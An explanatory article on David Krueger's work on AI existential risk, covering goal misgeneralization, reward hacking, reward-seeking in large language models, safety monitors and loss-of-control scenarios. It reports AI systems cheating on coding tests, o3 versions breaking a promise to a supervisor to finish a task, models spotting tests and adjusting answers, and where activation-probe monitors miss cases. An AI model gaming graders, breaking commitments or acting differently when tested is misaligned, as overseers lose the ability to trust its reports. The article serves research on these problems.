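# David Krueger's research and advocacy on existential risk from AI

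## Who is David Krueger, and how did he come to campaign against frontier AI development?

David Krueger is an American machine learning researcher who studies how AI systems fail. He also campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. He is an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila, the Montreal AI institute that deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded. In 2025 he started a nonprofit, Evitable, and he has spent 2026 on leave from the university.

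Krueger works on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and comparably bad loss of humanity's future. Such a loss includes outcomes in which people survive but lose for good the power to decide what happens to them. Krueger expects the danger to come mainly from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all tasks.

### How AI systems learn

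Today's frontier systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. To train a network, engineers feed it examples and measure how far its outputs fall from the desired ones, an error called the loss. They then compute, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the loss, adjust each weight a little accordingly, and repeat. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest and η is a small step size.

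Deep learning is this procedure applied to a network with many layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In an image network, the early layers come to respond to edges and the later ones to whole objects, without engineers programming these responses. Krueger described AI systems to a Canadian parliamentary committee as "grown—not built". This is slightly too strong, because engineers do choose the network's design, data and loss. But they don't choose the rule that the finished weights carry out, and often can't tell from the weights what it is.

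Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. At each step the system observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, such as points in a game. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and training shifts the policy toward actions that tend to bring a higher total reward. The reward may not measure what the designers want. For example, a video company may want satisfied viewers but can only count clicks and minutes watched, so it rewards its recommendation system for those. This measurable substitute is called a proxy reward, and a system can sometimes raise it by changing what viewers want instead of giving them what they already want.

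Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Burden's (2023) history of the field uses a wider definition, under which an aligned system behaves according to the values of some entity, whether a person, an institution or all of humanity. Under either definition, a company could align a system perfectly with its own wishes and leave everyone else worse off.

### From Hinton's course to an argument with Bengio

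Krueger earned a mathematics degree at Reed College, and he recalls believing as a student that nobody in AI had any idea how to build a machine with human abilities. In late 2012 he watched an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, whose group had just won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. A demonstration of a network that wrote text one character at a time impressed Krueger even more. The text rambled, but it contained invented words that looked like real ones. He had thought human-level AI was about a century away, and now he thought it might take a couple of decades.

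Krueger began a master's degree in Montréal in 2013 and stayed for a doctorate. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* profile lists Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville as the researchers he worked with. He told the parliamentary committee that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry about extinction, but found that almost nobody had thought about it. He has also described himself as the second person ever to enter AI largely out of fear of extinction, though this rests on his word alone and is nearly impossible to check because it depends on other people's motives. He thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had once supervised his internship, had preceded him by a couple of years.

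His early papers dealt with ordinary deep learning questions. Zoneout trains networks that process sequences by randomly holding parts of their memory fixed, and a 2017 study examined when networks memorize their examples instead of learning patterns. Risk Extrapolation (2021) trains a network to do about equally well in several environments, in the hope that it will also cope with unfamiliar ones. His later work on goal misgeneralization deals with a related problem, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for an unintended goal.

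The argument about extinction reached the Montréal group after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom argued that AI could vastly surpass people and then probably wipe them out. Newspapers ran simplified versions of his argument, which irritated most AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, then issued an open letter with a list of research priorities. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the fears. He posted the broadcast to his research group's mailing list with an article critical of the letter, and Krueger, one of his students, answered at once. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

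Krueger wrote that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He thought the priorities document showed how little anyone understood about almost every question it raised, so the right response was to redirect the field toward those questions, not merely to ask for more research. He quoted its argument that a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including people switching it off. Engineers might be able to design a system without that tendency, but the specialists Krueger cited regarded the problem as wide open. He conceded in a footnote that nobody had proved that AI would seek power and survival by default.

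Even then, Krueger ranked political change above research, because he expected competing countries, companies and individuals to give more weight to the immediate payoff of more powerful AI than to a distant risk. This argument rests on incentives, so it holds even if all of them understand the danger. He offered no remedy beyond a half-joking suggestion to start with world peace.

Bengio's side of the exchange is harder to judge, because it is known mainly from Krueger's recollections. Krueger recalls him saying that such worries came from people who "read too much science fiction", and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. The whale example counts against the idea that size alone produces intelligence, but it doesn't address the argument about switching a system off. Bengio may well have made better points in his eleven messages.

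Bengio later changed his mind. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction described below, and in September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He has since written an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. This doesn't establish that Krueger persuaded him, since years passed in between and AI changed a great deal in that time. The two men also still want somewhat different things. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, connects Bengio's letter with efforts to slow the release of unsafe models, which would gain time for regulation and for AI that is safe by design, but Krueger thinks slowing down is not enough.

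### Reward modelling, and doubts about technical fixes

In 2018 Krueger interned with the AI safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. There he co-wrote "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" with Jan Leike, the first author, and four others. The paper is a plan for training AI systems when designers can't write down what they want as a reward. A second model, the reward model, learns what they want from human feedback, such as people's judgements about which of two attempts at a task went better. Reinforcement learning then trains the main system to score well with the reward model.

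The group acknowledged that the plan assumes a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption seems reasonable for a backflip but doubtful for the design of a computer chip or a long legal argument. For such cases, the group proposed a recursive version in which people first train assistants on narrower evaluation tasks, then use them to judge the harder work. Errors can enter at every stage. The main system may also find behaviour that the reward model scores highly but people would reject, which is a form of reward hacking.

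Krueger moved to the University of Cambridge as an assistant professor in 2021 and led a research group there on deep learning and alignment. In a personal statement from those years (*David Krueger*, Future of Life Institute), he still counted reward modelling among the most promising approaches in the short term, though he wrote that it would probably need systems that generalize well to new situations and that it kept the hazards of reinforcement learning. He also described advanced AI as an unprecedented problem of global coordination and wrote that technical research was "unlikely to play a decisive" part in solving it. His turn to campaigning was therefore less of a conversion than the dates suggest, since he held this view while working as an alignment researcher and had expressed it to the mailing list as a student.

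### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

Krueger told the committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He addressed this publicly in April 2023 in a comment for New Scientist, *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023). It began with a White House press conference at which the press secretary could not keep from laughing at a question about whether AI might kill everyone. Krueger argued that the worry was not crazy and asked why so many AI researchers dismissed it.

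A month later many of them stopped dismissing it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that it kept the text short because people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and a short text would let experts see how many others shared that concern.

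Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities, but no leader from Meta signed.

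Krueger told the parliamentary committee that he initiated the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and he repeats this in his professional biography. The Center's press release did not mention him. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke for the project there, and the signature list shows Krueger as one Cambridge professor among many, so the claim depends on his own word. It is plausible, since "initiated" could mean only that he proposed the idea or got it started, while the Center gathered and verified the signatures. He also made the claim on the parliamentary record, where many well-placed people could contradict him.

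The signatures are good evidence that by 2023 leading researchers took extinction seriously as a possibility, but they are no evidence for Krueger's view of what governments should do about it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement left open how severe the risks were, how to reduce them and whose job that was. Altman could therefore sign it and go on building larger models, and a supporter of a complete halt could sign it too. In the forum discussion under the Center's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, one reader reported that the most common objection elsewhere online was regulatory capture, since large companies may welcome heavy regulation that keeps smaller rivals out. Another replied that most of the signatories were academics, who would gain nothing from that. A third suggested that academics had a motive too, because talk of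 extinction could draw attention away from present harms that they contribute to and could do something about.

### Government work and the return to Montréal

That summer the British government was assembling a team to assess the risks of frontier AI. When the team's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the responsible department had one researcher with experience of such systems. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Krueger would work with it as it planned its research before the first international AI Safety Summit, in November. At the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had decided to continue its work in a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute.

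Accounts of Krueger's rank there differ. The taskforce named Yarin Gal of Oxford research director in the same September announcement, and Computer Weekly described Krueger's role as consultative. But CIFAR, the Canadian research funder that now supports his chair, lists him as a former research director of the institute in its profile *David Krueger*, and he uses the title himself. He may have received it later that autumn. The official announcements confirm that he belonged to the small early team, but not that he was a director.

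According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger left the institute in early 2024, after six months, and has since dismissed many of the methods in use as "silly" and "BS". He told the parliamentary committee, more carefully, that existing tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. If he is right, the objection applies well beyond the institute, because governments and companies rely on such tests when they decide whether a new model should be released.

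Krueger left Cambridge for the Université de Montréal and Mila in 2024, and CIFAR appointed him to a research chair in 2025. By then he was spending more and more of his time on advocacy. In September 2026, when the AI industry's own plans for a slowdown were in the news, he responded that merely slowing AI development would not avert a catastrophe (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*).

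## What did his research show about AI systems pursuing unintended goals?

A trained system can end up pursuing an unintended goal for two reasons. Reward hacking occurs when designers reward the wrong thing and the system collects the reward in a way they dislike. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when they reward the right thing, if they do so only in situations where some other goal would have earned just as much. Krueger co-wrote the papers that first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in experiments and first defined reward hacking mathematically.

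### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game that generates its levels automatically. The agent starts on the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent reached it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

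The reward in this experiment was correct, since only the coin earned points. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points on every training level, so the reward favored neither goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Moving the coin created a distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets later, and the two goals now required different behavior.

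An agent that only runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident. In a 2023 replication in *CoinRun*, a baseline agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the trained agent. The trained agent could have done better because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

When just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents in the original study went for the coin far more often in testing, and more random levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. A maze experiment that Krueger proposed needed more variation. The agent had to find cheese near the top right corner, and it kept heading for the corner until the cheese could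 appear in quite a large region during training. More varied training therefore helps, but designers have to know what to vary. In CoinRun they knew because they had fixed the coin's position themselves, but nobody has a list of the accidental regularities in a frontier model's training.

In the group's keys-and-chests experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

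Calling "go right" the CoinRun agent's goal is an interpretation. The group tested one alternative, that the agent was heading for the end wall, by making the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But a separate part of the system, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall. The two parts had generalized differently, so it is doubtful that the system as a whole had a single goal.

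Krueger joined the project after the first version of the paper and proposed its formal definition, which compares two explanations of a system's path τ through an environment. One explanation treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function R, and averages over the possible reward functions:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of R. The other explanation, p_device(τ), averages in the same way over fixed rules that turn observations into actions without any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a path toward the wrong square a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, and mostly aimless wandering about 7 percent. However, the researchers had scripted these paths, and the calculation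 quickly becomes unworkable in complex environments. The definition makes the concept precise, but it offers no practical way to find out what goal a frontier model has learned.

### Reward hacking

The CoinRun agent did badly on its training reward once the coin moved, whereas a system that hacks its reward does well on the reward as written but fails at what the designers wanted. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also counts cases in which the reward is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug in the environment, and describes the boundary between the two kinds as fuzzy.

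Krueger shared the lead with Joar Skalse on the theoretical work. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared policies by their return, the total reward that each can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

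J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Suppose a system has only three policies to choose from, and its designers are considering two proxies, P and Q.

| Policy | True return | Return under P | Return under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Proxy P is hackable because switching from C to B raises the proxy return from 2 to 3 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2. Proxy Q is unhackable because no switch that raises Q lowers the true return. However, Q gives B and C the same return, so the system has no reason to prefer C, the better option.

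Q is no longer safe once the system can choose randomly between policies. Suppose policy M begins with a random choice, following C with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Its true return is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and its return under Q is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Switching from M to B raises the return under Q from 1.6 to 2 but lowers the true return from 2.2 to 2, so Q is hackable.

The group's main theorem generalizes this to the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions according to probabilities. In this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so policies with equal returns lie on flat, parallel surfaces.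 If the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward tilt differently, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, are considered, because these sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

With a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor identical to it in how it ranks the policies, as long as at least two of them behave differently. Such a proxy may be hard to find. The group imagined a robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

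Neither result establishes how often hacking happens. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if the two barely differ or training would never come across them. Skalse and colleagues called their definition arguably too strict and wrote that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but "particularly strict", and proves a proxy unhackable only relative to a set of two policies. The theorem is still relevant to the reward modelling plan that Krueger co-wrote in 2018. A reward model will almost never rank every possible policy correctly, so Skalse and colleagues recommended checking the resulting policy before use and limiting how hard training pushes on the learned reward. That advice seems sound. Their claim that such rewards "cannot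 be safely optimized" goes further than the theorem, and they acknowledged that developers had so far usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care.

A system can pursue the same reward in different ways. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. If the training algorithm only takes account of the current prediction, the incentive to change the audience stays hidden from the system. The researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This favours learners whose earlier choices have made their present task easier, even though the reward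 is unchanged. In one simple test, an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. The designers wanted it to consider only the current round, and ordinary learners did so, but population-based training with many learners often produced agents that gave up the half point. In a simulated news service, population-based training produced more accurate recommenders but also larger shifts in the users and their interests. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it can't show how much real services do. To remove the incentive, the researchers rotated learners through copies of the environment so that they could not benefit from their own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

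### Reward-seeking in large language models

Most of this evidence comes from small systems in games and simulations. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* whether this training teaches a model to do what its developers intend or to seek a high score from the grader. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, just as running right and getting the coin did in CoinRun's training levels.

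The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The late version of the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model had become much more sensitive to the grader during training.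 The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The change was much smaller when the documents set users, instead of the grader, against the leadership.

Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking, because a model can learn one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to work out what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking arises more like goal misgeneralization, since training failed to separate the intended goal from a substitute that earned just as much reward, and the group itself compares it to the coin example. It doesn't quite fit Langosco and colleagues' definition, though, which requires a low reward in the new situation, whereas a reward-seeking model keeps scoring well wherever there is a grader. If the grader is flawed, reward-seeking is likely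 to lead to reward hacking. Learning to reward hack also seems to make a model more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. In one of them, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In the other, it rose from 2 to 15.

The remedy that worked in CoinRun may therefore fail here, because more varied tasks don't penalize a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards. Randomly placed coins worked because they penalized agents that just ran right. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues cite related behaviour in newer systems. For example, the evaluation organisation METR recorded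 more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

### Can anyone show that an AI system is safe?

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 obstacles to assurance, meaning evidence strong enough to justify confidence that a system is safe. A failure to find danger does not provide that assurance. Krueger is the last of more than 40 authors and had an advisory role. Seven of the challenges concern scientific understanding, such as why abilities appear as models grow and how several models behave together. Six concern methods for developing and deploying models, including evaluations, defences against attackers, and interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The other five are social, and range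 from whose values a model should follow to how governments should regulate it. The paper also poses more than 200 research questions, each requiring roughly a dissertation's worth of work.

The paper argues against relying on tests alone by comparing language models with other engineering. Engineers' confidence in a bridge or an aircraft depends on understanding the physics as well as on trials, and there is no comparable theory for language models. The paper surveys open problems, so it can't establish that they are unsolvable.

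Krueger went further on 2 February 2026 in his testimony to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (official transcript, *Evidence*, 2026). He argued that tests cannot show that AI systems are safe, and that interpretability and alignment methods are not "technically adequate" either. He told members that developers can instil goals only approximately, and that even a small error might be disastrous in a superintelligent system. He also did not expect any amount of investment to solve the testing problem in the foreseeable future, which is part of his case for a moratorium. That forecast is much bolder than anything in the 2024 paper, which called for more research.

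CoinRun illustrates his point about tests. The agent would have scored very well on any number of test levels with the coin on the right, but a few levels with the coin elsewhere showed that it was not pursuing the coin. Højmark and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. If their method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they could not tell whether the model was free of it or the experiment was poorly set up. Some models also identified the experiment as a test and adjusted their answers.

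Krueger's claim is too strong, however, as a general claim about testing. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use, one can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 cases. For many products that is useful evidence of safety. The tests no longer support that conclusion if the situations change or the system behaves differently when tested, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would not be reassuring if a single failure could be catastrophic. Krueger was speaking about superintelligence, where his claim is much harder to rebut.

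The better reply to Krueger is that partial evidence can reduce risk without proving safety, and some of his own research supports this. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, describes monitors for conversations in which a model's output could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Since the model computes them anyway, the probe needs about a million times less computation than running a second language model on every conversation. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes conversation, the probes scored the high-stakes one higher more than 91 percent of the time on average, about as well as medium-sized language models.

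However, when the threshold was set to raise false alarms on only 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught just 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. If 1,000 of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag about 430 of them and miss 570, while also flagging roughly 10,000 low-stakes ones. The researchers therefore recommended using probes as a first filter, not as the only monitor. A looser threshold would miss fewer cases, and a model that uses more compute could sort out the false alarms. The probes also made crude mistakes. One classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency", and a request for "responsible money laundering" could go undetected.

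These probes detect risky situations, which is easier than detecting an unintended goal, but developers have begun to use similar methods for the harder task. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it. The monitor may have missed other cases, so the remaining 95 percent weren't necessarily free of the problem.

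## How, on his account, could humanity lose control to AI?

A system that pursues an unintended goal does limited harm as long as people can stop it. Krueger has co-written two accounts of how they could lose that ability. ARCHES, a 2020 report, concerns AI that transforms the Earth in ways people can neither reverse nor survive. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a slower loss, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state until people have little influence over any of them. ARCHES had already included this slower loss as one of several scenarios.

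### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger (2020) call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People must also be unable to stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. A system is still prepotent if people can steer the transformation a little.

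The definition of prepotence does not mention intelligence. Critch and Krueger thought that any of three abilities might be enough to make an AI system prepotent. It could do science and engineering better than all the world's leading experts together. It could copy itself and use up resources faster than people could react, much as a virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself. Or it could persuade nations to give up control of their resources. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Critch worked, announced the report in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations"* (2020), which describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come earlier. The announcement also calls the resulting threat "arguably inevitable". This goes further than the report, in which Critch and Krueger wrote that their main aim was not to show that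 a catastrophe was likely.

Prepotent AI could kill people without being hostile to them. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperatures, air pressure and radiation within narrow limits, whereas machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. Each route to extinction may be improbable, but there are many. Suppose survival depends on 20 conditions, and an unstoppable transformation has a 5 percent chance of ruining each one independently. The chance that all 20 remain intact is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so extinction is more likely than not. Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent system would probably be unsurvivable if nobody had tried to make it safe, just as a randomly generated planet would be.

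The comparison with a random planet is the weakest part of the argument. Companies train and select AI systems to be useful to people rather than picking them at random, and their own staff need a breathable atmosphere. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they don't say how large it is. The argument gives a good reason to think that survival would take deliberate work, but it can't show that the work would fail.

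Developers might deploy such a system without realising that it was prepotent, or because they wrongly believed that it was aligned, as someone could have believed of the CoinRun agent after watching only its training levels. They might also know the danger but lose the system to hackers, or release it deliberately out of indifference or malice. In other cases, no single developer would be to blame. For example, one group could be running a system that lacks a crucial ability when another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it.

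### Why aligning one system with one user is not enough

Much alignment research, including the reward modelling plan Krueger co-wrote in 2018, tries to make one system do what one user wants. Critch and Krueger classify problems by how many humans delegate work and how many AI systems receive it. An institution counts as one human if it is united enough to act like one.

| Type of delegation | Humans | AI systems | Example |
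|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One | One | A writer asks an assistant to edit a letter |
| Single/multi | One | Several | A company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Multi/single | Several | One | A city's residents share one traffic control system |
| Multi/multi | Several | Several | Rival banks run trading programs in one market |

They argue that single/single delegation will not last once it works for powerful systems. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree over how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, while competitors try to build their own. A technique for serving one user then has to work among many users whose aims conflict, and it has no way to resolve those conflicts.

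The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 illustrates the difficulty. Interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in prices. A program can do exactly what its owner wants and still contribute to a result that no owner wants. But the market recovered, and regulators could add safeguards afterwards because they could still halt trading. Critch and Krueger also cite successful coordination, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They did not predict which precedent AI would follow, though Critch said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that the most likely source of existential risk was the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their owners. The pair recommended working on multi/multi problems before a crisis,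 and their 29 research directions range from making a single system's behaviour understandable to overseeing many systems on behalf of many people.

In one of the report's scenarios, companies run entirely by AI outcompete those run by people, first perhaps in finance and manufacturing and later in mining and forestry. People can bargain with the automated companies as long as those companies need human workers, customers or suppliers. They lose that bargaining power once the companies can supply one another with everything they need. The machine economy could then be prepotent even if no single company in it was, and its waste or consumption of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable.

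### Gradual disempowerment

ARCHES deals only with extinction, while *Position*, the conference version of "Gradual Disempowerment", also covers futures in which people survive but fare badly. In it, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a permanent loss of human influence would itself be an existential catastrophe. Krueger is the fifth of the six authors.

Their argument begins with why large institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without them. A factory needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An employer who treats staff badly enough will lose them, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed, even under governments that hold no elections.

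AI weakens the implicit influence as it replaces human labour and thought. Nobody has to intend this, because competition rewards firms that replace staff with cheaper AI. Explicit influence then declines too, because people without wages have less to spend and officials who don't depend on the public can more easily ignore it. AI can also worsen faults that institutions already have. For example, a media company that profits from holding people's attention at the expense of their interests will hold it more effectively with better AI.

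Losses in one area then speed up losses in the others. Firms that grow rich through AI can fund lobbying and media that favour more automation. People who get their news and much of their companionship from AI may come to support laws that give it more responsibility, and those laws open more of the economy to it.

Government revenue provides an example of how humanity could lose control without any AI system disobeying anyone. Suppose that taxes on workers' wages and spending bring in four fifths of a state's revenue, and half the workforce strikes for a month. The state loses 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 3.3 percent of a year's revenue. Years later, AI firms have replaced many workers and pay four fifths of all taxes. The same strike now costs the state about 0.8 percent, and the state has much more to fear from an AI firm that threatens to move abroad. It therefore spends on power stations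 and data centres before schools, whose graduates will pay little tax. Automated policing leaves it with fewer officers who might refuse an order. Citizens can still vote, but the parties depend on AI firms' money and voters learn about politics from media that AI produces.

This argument is based on incentives, and no country has gone through the whole sequence. The nearest precedents are rentier states, which get their income from oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens. Many of them are unresponsive to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can evidently survive a change in the state's source of income. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its experience can't show what would happen if a state stopped needing them for anything.

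### Signs and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture it produces, and how large a part it plays in lawmaking, courts and security forces. These figures would measure how much AI does, but not whether people lose influence as a result. A minister may gain control over a budget by using AI to understand it, but loses control by signing whatever the AI drafts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the 2025 paper's research priorities include distinguishing AI use from loss of human influence, finding the tipping points beyond which people can't recover that influence, and measuring which countermeasures work. It adds that even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without one, it is hard to say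 what evidence would count against the theory.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a related but smaller problem, "situational disempowerment", in real conversations with chatbots. Relying on an AI system can distort a person's view of reality or lead them to judgements that are not authentically their own. Deferring to the system isn't enough to count as disempowerment. The paper describes the 2025 scenario as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment, so its observations of individuals can't confirm that institutions are drifting away from human control. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents acting alone. If so, the early stages could be hard to recognise, because the people in those teams may be doing very well.

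Labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, seems a natural but inconclusive warning sign. It should fall if AI replaces workers on a large scale, but it can also fall for other reasons. The US share dropped by several percentage points in the 2000s, long before companies had language models, and economists have variously blamed foreign competition, the growing dominance of large firms and older kinds of automation. The share can also fall while workers earn more. If national income rises from 100 to 110 and pay rises from 60 to 63, labour's share falls from 60 to about 57 percent. To implicate AI, researchers would have to show that the share fell most where AI had taken over the most work, and rule out other changes in the same industries. Even that wouldn't show that workers had lost political power, since people who lose income may keep it.

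Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies including human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important sectors. They also suggest AI delegates that could represent ordinary people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. Most of these measures have drawbacks, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind those that don't. The competition that causes the problem therefore also makes the remedies hard to adopt unless countries act together.

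### Would people resist?

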